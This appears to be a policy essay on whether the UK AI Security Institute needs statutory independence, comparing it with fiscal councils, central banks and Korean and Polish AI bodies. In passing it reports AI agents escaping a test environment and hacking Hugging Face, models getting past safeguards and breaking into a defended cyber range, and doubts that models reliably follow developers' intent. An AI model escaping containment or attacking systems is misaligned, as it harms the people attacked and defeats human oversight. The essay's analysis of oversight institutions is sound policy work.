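Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the government within days. He merged DSIT with the business and trade department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Ball wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government.

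AISI probably moved to the Cabinet Office as part of these changes. By 23 September the Cabinet Office was announcing appointments at the institute, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was writing to MPs from a Cabinet Office address. The move was most likely meant to create "a stronger, more strategic centre", which was the government's reason for the whole reorganisation in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

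The AI Security Institute's website still named DSIT at the end of November, after the move. A prime minister may need to lay an order before Parliament to transfer powers that an act has given to a particular minister, but AISI had no such powers, so the move required little formality.

The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister but made it less clear which MPs should oversee it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examines the merged department, which AISI has left. The committee still questioned the institute in October, so AISI has not yet escaped scrutiny.

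### Leaders without terms

Parliament has no say in who leads AISI. Beyond ordinary employment rights, no law sets a term for its leaders or limits the grounds for removing them. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who leads on research. Oliver Ilott was director when he and Leung looked back on the institute's early work in *Our First Year*.

The institute's leadership overlaps closely with the government's. Jade Leung, who wrote that review with Ilott, became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024 and later also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung was therefore in charge of the institute's technical work while advising the prime minister, even though the institute's findings could reflect badly on the prime minister's policies.

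Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The announcement, from the Cabinet Office, Burnham and Narayan, gave no length of term for either government role.

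This arrangement is practical because an adviser who understands the tests can explain them quickly to people with power. But when Leung speaks in public, outsiders may struggle to tell the assessor's judgement from the government's position. The OECD's rule against policy roles would keep a fiscal council's leaders out of this situation.

A statute would not resolve every conflict of interest. ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, was created by an act of Parliament. Its chair, Matt Clifford, still took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair. Onwurah called this a clear conflict in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Clifford had also been an AI adviser to the prime minister. Any statute for AISI would have to come with rules on outside jobs.

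### Money, staff and pay

The Associated Press estimates that AISI's budget is about eight times that of the US centre, which implies roughly $80 million a year. Bloomberg has described AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in the spring of 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By October 2026 AISI had more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan (2026) in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London.

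The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the autumn Budget had provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, in addition to £200 million from the previous spending review. It is unclear how much of this money AISI will receive, and its share has no legal protection. The OBR's budget has no legal protection either, but it is published as a separate three-year figure, so a cut would be easy to see.

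AISI pays less than the private companies that compete for its staff. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has been effective at bringing top technical talent into government, and they call its technical staff its most critical asset. These staff are presumably drawn partly by the chance to examine models that almost nobody outside the companies that built them has seen. If so, losing access to unreleased models would also make it harder to recruit and keep people.

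### Access by invitation

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests leading models before and after release and gives its findings to the developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described their voluntary work with the British and American institutes. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI had earlier highlighted the "deep system access" that developers provided.

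Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But the arrangement does not require developers to delay a release until AISI is satisfied.

A member of the House of Lords raised one such case on 16 June 2026, according to the Hansard transcript *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The peer said AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer asked the government to give AISI a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models.

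The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but did not say whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses first. She said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves. On legislation, she repeated that industry regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks in their own fields.

Releasing a model after an unfavourable test is not necessarily reckless, because testers find some weakness in nearly every model. The company may have repaired the worst flaws or judged the remaining risk acceptable, but the Lords could not tell which from the minister's answer. Britain had tested both models in advance but had no power to stop them. By the time the minister answered, the US government had used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw them, and another peer understood that security flaws were the reason.

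### Seventeen days without new models

The US government also had power over AISI's access to new models. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The office's head had reportedly helped halt publication at the American testing centre in June. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, "because they're American companies".

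Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model for testing.

The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Since Anthropic had held back a model before the first report, AISI probably lacked some of its usual access for longer than that.

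A British law could not have fully prevented this. Parliament could require companies to show AISI a model before selling it in Britain, but it could not protect an American company that defied the American government. A legal duty would still have made the request more costly to obey, because a company that withheld a model from AISI could not have sold it in Britain. Because the agreement was only voluntary, Anthropic could comply with the White House without breaking any British rule.

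### What it publishes, and who decides

AISI publishes more regularly than the American centre now does. Its June 2026 releases included a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, and some of the software it uses for its evaluations. It has also released a Frontier AI Trends Report, which the government presented as the clearest public picture so far of what advanced AI can do.

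Ministers have readily shared the credit for the institute's work. In the UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the report showed how seriously Britain took the responsible development of AI. The release also quoted Leung, identified as both the prime minister's adviser and the institute's chief technology officer.

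In 2023 DSIT promised that the institute would "appropriately share" its findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public. No law specifies who decides what is appropriate, so a minister has the last word by default because AISI is part of a government department. Developers also have some influence, since a company that dislikes a published result can share less information next time. Outsiders can request documents under freedom of information law, but its exemptions for national security and commercial secrets would cover much of what the institute knows.

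The directors' letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026 best shows how openly AISI can speak when the prime minister wants it to. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they doubted current safety methods would work on more powerful systems and knew of no way to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that they also described how far companies had already automated AI development. OpenAI, for example, had valued its research agents' September usage at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. AISI has no legal power to demand the records behind OpenAI's figure.

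The institute published the letter the next day because Burnham asked it to. If he had wanted to keep it private, the directors would have had to defy him to release it, whereas the OBR has a legal duty to publish its main reports.

Burnham also gave the institute a diplomatic role. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Its technical knowledge makes it an obvious choice for this work, but an institute that helps write the standards may later find it harder to report that they are not working.

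### The promised law

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models, and it made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI says that Kyle said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. It also says that the government promised to make AISI a statutory body in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for using AI to help the economy grow. A bill was in preparation for a time, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

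A law that imposed strict duties on AI developers could still leave a minister in control of AISI's leaders, budget and publications. Parliament could also give AISI a secure legal existence without regulating AI companies.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, but did not mention the institute.

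Pressure grew in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his speech at Imperial College on 12 October, Narayan went slightly further and said the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

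The next day, AISI and senior government officials gave evidence to Byrne's committee. Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act.

In his speech, Narayan compared the present to the Industrial Revolution, when early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. Though he did not intend it to, his example also supports a statute for AISI. The 1833 act gave the inspectors a right to enter the mills, while AISI's experts need companies' consent to get access.

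The government does have one new power, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harm from illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that ministers had not used it by October.

### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report on the subject, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

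One gap is that AISI has no statutory powers to access models. The committee praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or that companies will disclose incidents. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety, as the Lords case had suggested five months earlier.

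Companies' safety claims also lack independent verification. The committee also found that developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model, that incident reporting is not mandatory, and that the authorities lack powers to restrict or halt a model's use. AISI's tests partly fill the verification gap for the models it sees, but it cannot insist on checking a claim that a company prefers to keep private.

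The committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator. The committee wanted the government, advised by research institutions and answerable to Parliament, to make the final decisions about which risks society should accept. ControlAI would instead make AISI the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards, which would remove the separation between assessing a model and deciding what to do about it.

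The committee favoured a combination of new legal measures, including targeted regulation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. None of the ten gaps it identified concerns AISI's independence from ministers. The committee said the institute's access to talent and to companies' cooperation needs protection, but its list omits a secure term for the institute's directors and a duty to publish. A law that filled all ten gaps could therefore give the institute stronger powers over companies while leaving it just as easy for a prime minister to redirect.

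Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, which would mean January 2027. Burnham indicated some of his thinking on 30 November, when he called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check that developers were managing the risks, and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. But he announced no new domestic legal powers for AISI. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations.

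### The case for staying informal

Ministers have some good reasons to leave AISI as it is, and the best is probably that companies trust it. The minister in the Lords debate said AISI gets early access because developers respect it. A company that fears a fine or a ban may let its lawyers decide what to show the testers, and if the law required companies to provide models, they might give AISI only the minimum. Testers often need more than that to find serious flaws, including help from the engineers who built the model.

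This is an argument against giving AISI the power to punish companies, and perhaps against compulsory access. It has little bearing on whether the institute's leaders should have fixed terms or a duty to publish. Trust also did not protect the institute in September, when the companies' own government asked them to withhold their models.

Recruitment is a weaker reason not to make AISI a separate body. The change would involve new contracts and a period of uncertainty, during which AI companies could hire its staff away. But researchers who worry about political interference might be more willing to join an institute that a minister could not redirect by letter.

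Having no statute also let AISI move quickly. Ministers created it without waiting for a bill, and it was publishing test results within about six months. It could start work on criminal misuse as soon as Kyle decided it should. An act that defined "advanced AI" in technical detail might be out of date before it took effect. But Parliament could write a short act that secured the institute's existence and its right to publish, and leave the choice of tests to its staff. The OBR and the Bank of England's rate-setting committee also began without a statute, but each had one within about a year, whereas AISI is now in its fourth year without one.

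## How assessing AI risk differs from forecasting budgets and setting interest rates

Fiscal councils and central banks use figures that governments collect on a regular schedule. An AI assessor tests privately owned products, cannot safely publish everything it finds, and may have to warn about a disaster that has never happened. These differences limit what the assessor can borrow from economics, though some are smaller than they look.

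### Judging an estimate of something rare

Statisticians publish inflation every month, so anyone can see whether a central bank is hitting its target. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are much harder to check. Suppose one assessor puts it at 1 per cent a year and another at 3 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90 per cent if the first is right and 74 per cent if the second is, so a quiet decade would do little to show which of them was right.

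The table follows someone who starts out thinking the two estimates equally likely to be correct.

| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this if the yearly risk is 1% | Chance of this if the yearly risk is 3% | Confidence that 1% is the right estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 89% |

Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 144 years without a catastrophe. That calculation assumes a constant risk, but developers keep releasing more capable models, and a quiet year with the old models is weak evidence about the new ones. A quiet decade might also mean that governments acted on the higher estimate and prevented a catastrophe.

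An assessor can still build a track record on narrower claims. AISI measures a model's "time horizon" for hacking, which is the length of the tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months.

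Starting from 16 minutes, the slower rate gives a horizon of about 45 minutes after a year, and the faster one gives about 94 minutes. A year of testing should therefore be enough to tell them apart. It took less than that, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially beat both trends in the spring of 2026. AISI does not present its curve as a prediction, but outsiders can treat it as one and check it against later results. They can also compare it with the 4.2-month doubling time implied by results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software tasks.

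AISI's tasks are already becoming too easy to measure the time horizons of the most capable models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, none takes longer than 12, and the two models that beat the trend complete nearly all of them. AISI caps how much text a model can process on each task, partly because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable, but the results understate what they can do.

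AISI had the same problem with its hardest test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Admitting the error in public was useful, but "a lot longer" is too vague to score. An assessor could build a proper record by stating beforehand how likely it thinks a model is to pass a test by a given date.

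An assessor that forecasts models' capabilities well could still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe. AISI says its trend does not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems, and the risk also depends on who uses the models and for what. The public can check an assessor's measurements within months but can judge its estimate of catastrophic risk only by the reasoning behind it, so the assessor needs to publish that reasoning as well.

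### Data in private hands

A state can pass a law giving its fiscal council access to budget figures because the state holds those figures. But the models that AISI most wants to test belong to American companies. When the White House asked those companies in September 2026 to hold back new models, it cited the security of US systems, not AISI's findings or relations with British ministers. The White House would probably have made the same request even if Parliament had given AISI every protection the OBR has.

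The AI Security Institute (AISI) can partly make up for a lack of company cooperation by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that was best at hacking at the time of the tests, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months. An earlier internal comparison had put the gap at 6 to 10 months. Even if every leading company refused to help, an assessor could therefore still tell the public what freely available AI can do, which is roughly what the best closed models could do several months earlier.

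However, it would miss the newest dangers, which a government most wants to know about before release. It could test closed models once they were on sale, but only with their safeguards on, whereas AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards off.

### What an assessor cannot publish

Even a bare score on a hacking test could help a criminal choose which AI model to try when attacking a hospital, whereas a borrowing forecast is no use for such an attack.

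Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, criticised the secrecy of bank supervisors in a lecture on his book about independent agencies. Tucker (2018) observed in *Unelected Power* that supervisors insist they cannot disclose the state of individual banks, so legislators cannot properly oversee them until a bank has failed. He called this a "trust us" regime and judged it inconsistent with democratic values.

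An AI assessor can avoid the worst of this because many useful results are safe to publish. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used two years of tests to show how quickly models were improving. The Zero Energy results included the time and cost of each break-in. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage. A company can see from these figures how cheap such an attack has become, but they don't reveal how to carry one out.

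Pooled results can hide which developer's model did badly. Some findings will have to stay secret in any case. If the minister alone decides which ones, the minister could suppress an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. A few legislators with security clearance could read the withheld reports and say whether the secrecy was justified.

### Who punishes a government for ignoring its assessor

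Investors sold the pound and British government bonds within days of the 2022 mini-budget, which the chancellor had announced without asking the OBR for a forecast. They stood to lose money because bonds fall in value when a government borrows more than investors expect. Few people lose money immediately when a government shelves a test of an AI model. After the American centre was reportedly told in June 2026 to stop publishing its model reviews, members of Congress wrote critical letters, but the administration faced no visible penalty.

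Some businesses have a practical interest in an assessor's findings. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Companies that run large networks, and insurers that cover them against cyberattacks, might complain if an assessor stopped publishing such results. But their interest is mostly in hacking, and probably no industry would miss a report on whether people could lose control of an AI system.

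Customers' complaints would also take effect much more slowly than a bond sale. Legal duties to publish findings and to tell legislators when an expected test has not taken place therefore matter more for an AI assessor than for a fiscal council, because little else deters suppression.

### Pressure from the companies being tested

Pressure on a fiscal council comes mainly from the government whose budget it judges. An AI assessor also faces pressure from the companies that give it access to their models and can offer its staff better-paid jobs. Even without a bribe or a threat, an assessor may soften a report to keep that access, and a tester may do so in the hope of being hired by a developer.

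Officials with conflicts of interest commonly recuse themselves, stepping aside from particular decisions. When the chair of the research agency ARIA took a lobbying job at Anthropic, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked ministers whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. The question matters even more for an assessor with only a handful of companies to test, because a senior official who stepped aside from one company's models would miss much of the work.

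Research on banking suggests that legal independence helps supervisors resist a powerful industry. Bank Underground describes an index of supervisors' independence in 98 countries from 1999 to 2019. A rise of one unit on the index was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the share of a bank's loans that borrowers were failing to repay, whatever the bank's political connections or market power. The researchers chose bad loans as their measure because supervisors can observe and influence them. They could not test whether independence prevents banking crises because crises are too rare. The benefits were largest where the central bank is the supervisor, but other researchers should check that result because the study comes from the staff of a central bank that supervises banks.

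The industry also has a reason to resist independence. Howard Davies (2020), the first chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, noted that an earlier version of the research linked independent supervision to slightly less lending, though some of the loans not made may have been bad ones.

Another defence is to have more than one assessor. Fraccaroli, in *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*, argues that an industry must spend more to capture two supervisors than to capture one. AISI and the American centre already provide some of this protection, since each could contradict a report that the other had softened. But a second assessor helps most when it has its own means of getting access, and these two both need the consent of the same few developers, so a developer could shut out both almost as easily as one.

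### Speed

In November 2026 AISI spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to Constantin. OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards, and AISI published its results on 1 December. The OBR reports on the accuracy of its forecasts once a year, but an AI assessment body on that schedule would often describe models that their developers had already replaced.

Vacancies would also do more harm at an AI risk assessment body. The OBR waited almost seven months for a nominee as chair in 2025–26 without missing a forecast. During a similar gap at AISI, what models can do could change a lot. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a weakly defended network for the first time, and by November two models could break into Zero Energy in every completed attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance.

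A statute could handle this pace by tying reports to events, such as the release of a major model, instead of the calendar. Building the tests is harder. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models were outpacing the benchmarks meant to measure them. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, slightly longer than the 4.7 months AISI had estimated for the best models' time horizon to double. More staff and money could shorten that time, but legal independence would not.

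### When unelected officials should have power

Even a well-designed independent body takes some power away from elected politicians, and that needs to be justified. Tucker proposes seven conditions that a task should meet before a legislature hands it to officials whom politicians cannot easily control. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them from his book on central banks and regulators. The table applies them to an AI body that tests models and publishes the results, and to one that can stop a company from releasing a model.

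| Tucker's condition | AI assessor | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Mostly: test for named dangers and report the results | Doubtful: there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a serious harm | Mostly: few people openly favour hiding dangers | No: people disagree about how much risk the benefits justify |
| Politicians would struggle to keep their own promises | Yes: bad findings are tempting to hide | Yes: rules are tempting to relax when growth is slow |
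| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Partly: tests reveal abilities but soon become too easy | Doubtful: AISI's directors expect current safety methods to fall short on stronger systems |
| The body makes no big choices about values, or about who gains and loses | Mostly, if politicians choose the subjects | No: blocking a model shifts money and power between companies and countries |
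| The legislature can oversee the body | Partly: some findings must stay secret | Partly, for the same reason |
| Officials value their reputation enough to stick to the goal | Probably: other researchers can check published work | Uncertain: outsiders would find its decisions harder to check |

The third condition is the closest link to central banking. A government gains from promising to publish every finding, because people will then believe the reassuring ones. But when a finding is alarming, the government gains from hiding it. People can foresee this and will discount even honest reassurance, much as workers discount a promise of low inflation. The promise is easier to believe if an independent assessor controls publication.

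The assessor partly controls whether the condition on oversight is met. In a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained that AISI had left a July request to meet MPs unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. AISI did give evidence in October, but a body that wants protection from ministers will need a better record of answering to legislators.

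An AI regulator does not meet the conditions that matter most to Tucker, who would leave big questions of values and distribution to elected politicians. He also rejects the argument that some subjects are too technical for politicians, since an independent body could advise in public and leave the decision to them. An AI assessor would have roughly this role. But Tucker sees risks in advice too, and said that an advisory role for central banks would also need "a carefully designed statutory framework".

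Parliament could make a regulator easier to justify by taking the hardest decision itself. It might ban the release of any model that scores above a set level on a particular test, and leave the regulator only to enforce the ban. But tests become outdated so quickly as models improve that Parliament would have to keep changing the level, or let the regulator change it, which would return the decision to the regulator.

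If a law automatically blocked every model that AISI judged dangerous, AISI would in effect be making the decision, and it would have to meet the conditions for a regulator. Tucker's rules for designing such bodies include long, staggered terms and approval of appointments by two separate parties, which resembles how the OBR's leaders are appointed. He would also bar independent agencies from imposing ruinous fines or bringing criminal prosecutions.

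### Financial stability as a closer comparison

Many central banks also try to keep the financial system safe, for example by supervising banks and setting how much capital they must hold. This work looks more like an AI assessor's job than setting interest rates does. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), argued in *Central bank independence* that independence is less secure for this work than for monetary policy, and not secure enough.

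Bailey's first reason is that inflation can be measured against a single numerical target, but financial stability is the absence of a crisis, and "success in the world of financial stability comes when nothing happens". His second is that interest rates affect the whole economy, whereas rules for banks affect particular firms, which lobby against them. In his experience, challenges to independence are most forceful when officials regulate individual firms. Other parts of government also want a say, because decisions about banks may affect growth or who can borrow.

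Bailey added that the pressure follows a cycle. Governments neglected financial stability before the 2008 crisis and became very interested in it afterwards. As a crisis recedes, lobbying grows and warnings lose their force, even though the good years are the best time to prepare. He quoted the economist Hyman Minsky, who wrote that people naturally come to believe a new era has begun. Bailey thought Minsky's point was proved when someone suggested, after an earlier speech, that it was time to "retire Minsky".

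Most of this also applies to AI risk assessment. An AI assessor has no single target, it studies a few powerful firms, and years without a disaster would make its warnings easier to dismiss. Financial stability is therefore a better guide than inflation to the difficulties an assessor will face. The research on bad loans also offers some hope that independence can help even when nobody can measure success directly.

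The comparison with bank supervisors is limited because they have advantages that AI assessors lack. They can learn from many past banking crises, and they usually have legal powers to inspect banks and make them change. AISI has neither power over the companies it studies. A fiscal council is still the better model for an assessor's legal form because it, like AISI, reports without making decisions.

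Bailey's proposed remedy is to unite both of a central bank's jobs under one objective, the value of money. This does not transfer easily either, because AI safety has no equally simple objective that voters already understand and care about. For monetary policy, the value of money means stable prices. For financial stability, it means that a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in another, though Bailey left open whether this covers everything financial stability requires. OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey’s rethink of central bank independence needs one more step* (2026) welcomed the broader defence of independence but argued that he could take it further.

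In September, Bailey (2026) argued in *The institutional form of independent central banks* that central banks are independent not only because of their technical expertise but also to protect public goods from short-term political pressure, while remaining democratically accountable. An AI assessor could make a similar case for its independence, since honest information about dangerous models benefits people who will never read a test report. If political support follows the cycle Bailey describes, politicians will be most willing to listen soon after an incident such as the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, and less willing with each quiet year.

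## Which protections would help AI assessors

A government that wants to protect its AI assessor will probably not grant every protection at once, so it matters which ones would have made a difference so far. We can test this roughly against the recent histories of the American centre (CAISI) and Britain's AISI. The answers are partly guesses about how politicians would have behaved, and a minister who cannot apply pressure in one way may try another.

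### A founding law

If a body is established by statute, a government must act in public to close or redirect it, although Hungary's Parliament showed that a determined majority can do so within weeks.

If an act had fixed the American centre's duties before 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would probably have had to ask Congress before telling the centre to resist foreign regulation. In Britain, Peter Kyle ended AISI's work on bias by ministerial decision. A sensible act would still let ministers choose AISI's subjects, but it could make them lay the choice before Parliament in advance. MPs could then have objected before Kyle's decision took effect, though he would probably still have got his way.

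A founding law would have done less to prevent other changes. Officials could still have asked the American centre to report informally to the White House. And because a government can give the important work to other agencies without changing an assessor's duties, Trump could still have told other agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, as he did in June 2026.

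A founding law can also go out of date, which is a reason to state the body's purpose broadly and leave the methods to its staff.

### What South Korea's and Poland's laws provide

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has a legal basis but little visible independence. It opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, according to the OECD (2026). Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that the Act has the science minister establish, designate or operate the institute. The minister therefore seems free to decide which organisation does the job.

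The Act's table of contents lists 46 articles, one of which covers the institute (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Many of the others promote the AI industry, for example by supporting start-ups, data centres and expansion abroad. The ministry therefore both promotes AI and controls the body that studies its dangers.

For 2027 the ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. The figures are from *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on data that a member of parliament obtained. The ratio alone does not show that safety is underfunded, since computing infrastructure costs far more than testing. But it does show that an alarming report that slowed the industry down would hurt the work on which the ministry spends far more.

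ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) proposed amending the Act to let the institute test models already in use and publish the results. ITIF, an American think tank, also wanted to replace many of the Act's paperwork requirements for companies, so support for a stronger assessor does not come only from people who want stricter regulation.

Poland offers a harder test, because its government set out to create an independent body. The Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI) is a regulator that enforces the EU's AI Act in Poland, while the EU's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that a body like AISI would test. The changes to KRiBSI's design are still relevant to any new AI body.

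In September 2025 Poland's digital ministry proposed a commission with its own bureau, 100 staff by 2027 and a ten-year budget of 448 million złoty, about €105 million. According to *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a paper by the European think tank interface, the finance ministry objected that EU law did not require a new agency. It suggested putting the work inside the digital ministry, and later inside the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry then drafted two versions of the law, and the government chose the cheaper one, which placed the commission's staff in the digital ministry and cut their planned number to 70.

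A January 2026 draft still gave the commission's chair sole authority over personnel matters for those staff. By late February that authority had passed to the ministry's director general, who only had to cooperate with the chair.

The final act, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), kept the staff in the ministry. It limits spending to 23.7 million złoty in 2027, rising to 29.7 million in 2035. The limits for the ten years total about 248 million złoty, 45 per cent less than the first plan. The chair must cut costs if spending is at risk of exceeding a limit, but the government does not have to provide funding up to that limit.

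The act declares that the commission's members and the ministry staff who work on its behalf are independent. This gives an employee grounds to refuse an improper instruction, but it does not help if the ministry leaves posts empty or moves its best investigators to other work. Poland has one outside safeguard that Korea lacks, because the EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".

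A law alone is therefore not enough. Korea's law leaves the minister in charge of the institute, and Poland's protects decision-makers much better than it protects the staff and money they depend on.

### Keeping a leader in post

Fixed terms have protected officials only where someone outside the government was able and willing to enforce them, as American judges did for Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve.

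It is unclear whether a rule allowing removal only for cause would have saved Collin Burns, who was out of the top job at the American centre after four days in April 2026. If Burns had already taken office, his earlier work for Anthropic, which was already known, would have been a weak ground for dismissal. But by one account he was still completing paperwork, and tenure rules do not protect someone who has not yet started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned, so the rule would not have applied unless someone had forced him out.

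If the legislature had held a public hearing on Burns's appointment, the department would have found it awkward to drop him over facts already raised there. A legislature's veto over dismissal can work within days, but it fails if the governing party's members vote as their leaders tell them. For-cause removal relies on judges, who may take months but do not depend on the governing party. Each protection covers the other's weakness, so a legislature that can lawfully combine them has good reason to do so.

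Poland has combined these protections. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, appoints KRiBSI's chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and both houses must agree to a dismissal. The grounds for dismissal include a conviction for a deliberate crime, an illness lasting more than three months and a breach of the rules on conflicts of interest. In the last case, only the Social Council for AI, an advisory body, can start the dismissal.

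Two details could still cause problems. If the Senate does not vote within a month, the law treats this as consent. The rule stops senators from blocking an appointment by delaying it, but it also covers dismissals, so a chair could lose the post because the Senate did nothing. The grounds for dismissal also leave out poor performance, so Parliament could have to keep an ineffective chair for five years.

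The first appointment showed how much a veto depends on having a choice of candidates. Twenty-two civil society groups asked parliament to publish the list of candidates and question them in public (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI*, 2026). By 11 September only one person had come forward (Łozińska, *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, 2026). She was Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy department director in the digital ministry, which also supplies the commission's staff.

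Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reports that civil society groups asked Krzypkowska about the commission's independence at the hearing, and that she planned early inspections of systems that assess workers' emotions and of apps that "undress" people in photos. Her background does not show that she will defer to the ministry, and it may help her work with its staff. But when a hearing has only one candidate, parliament can test that person but cannot compare them with others.

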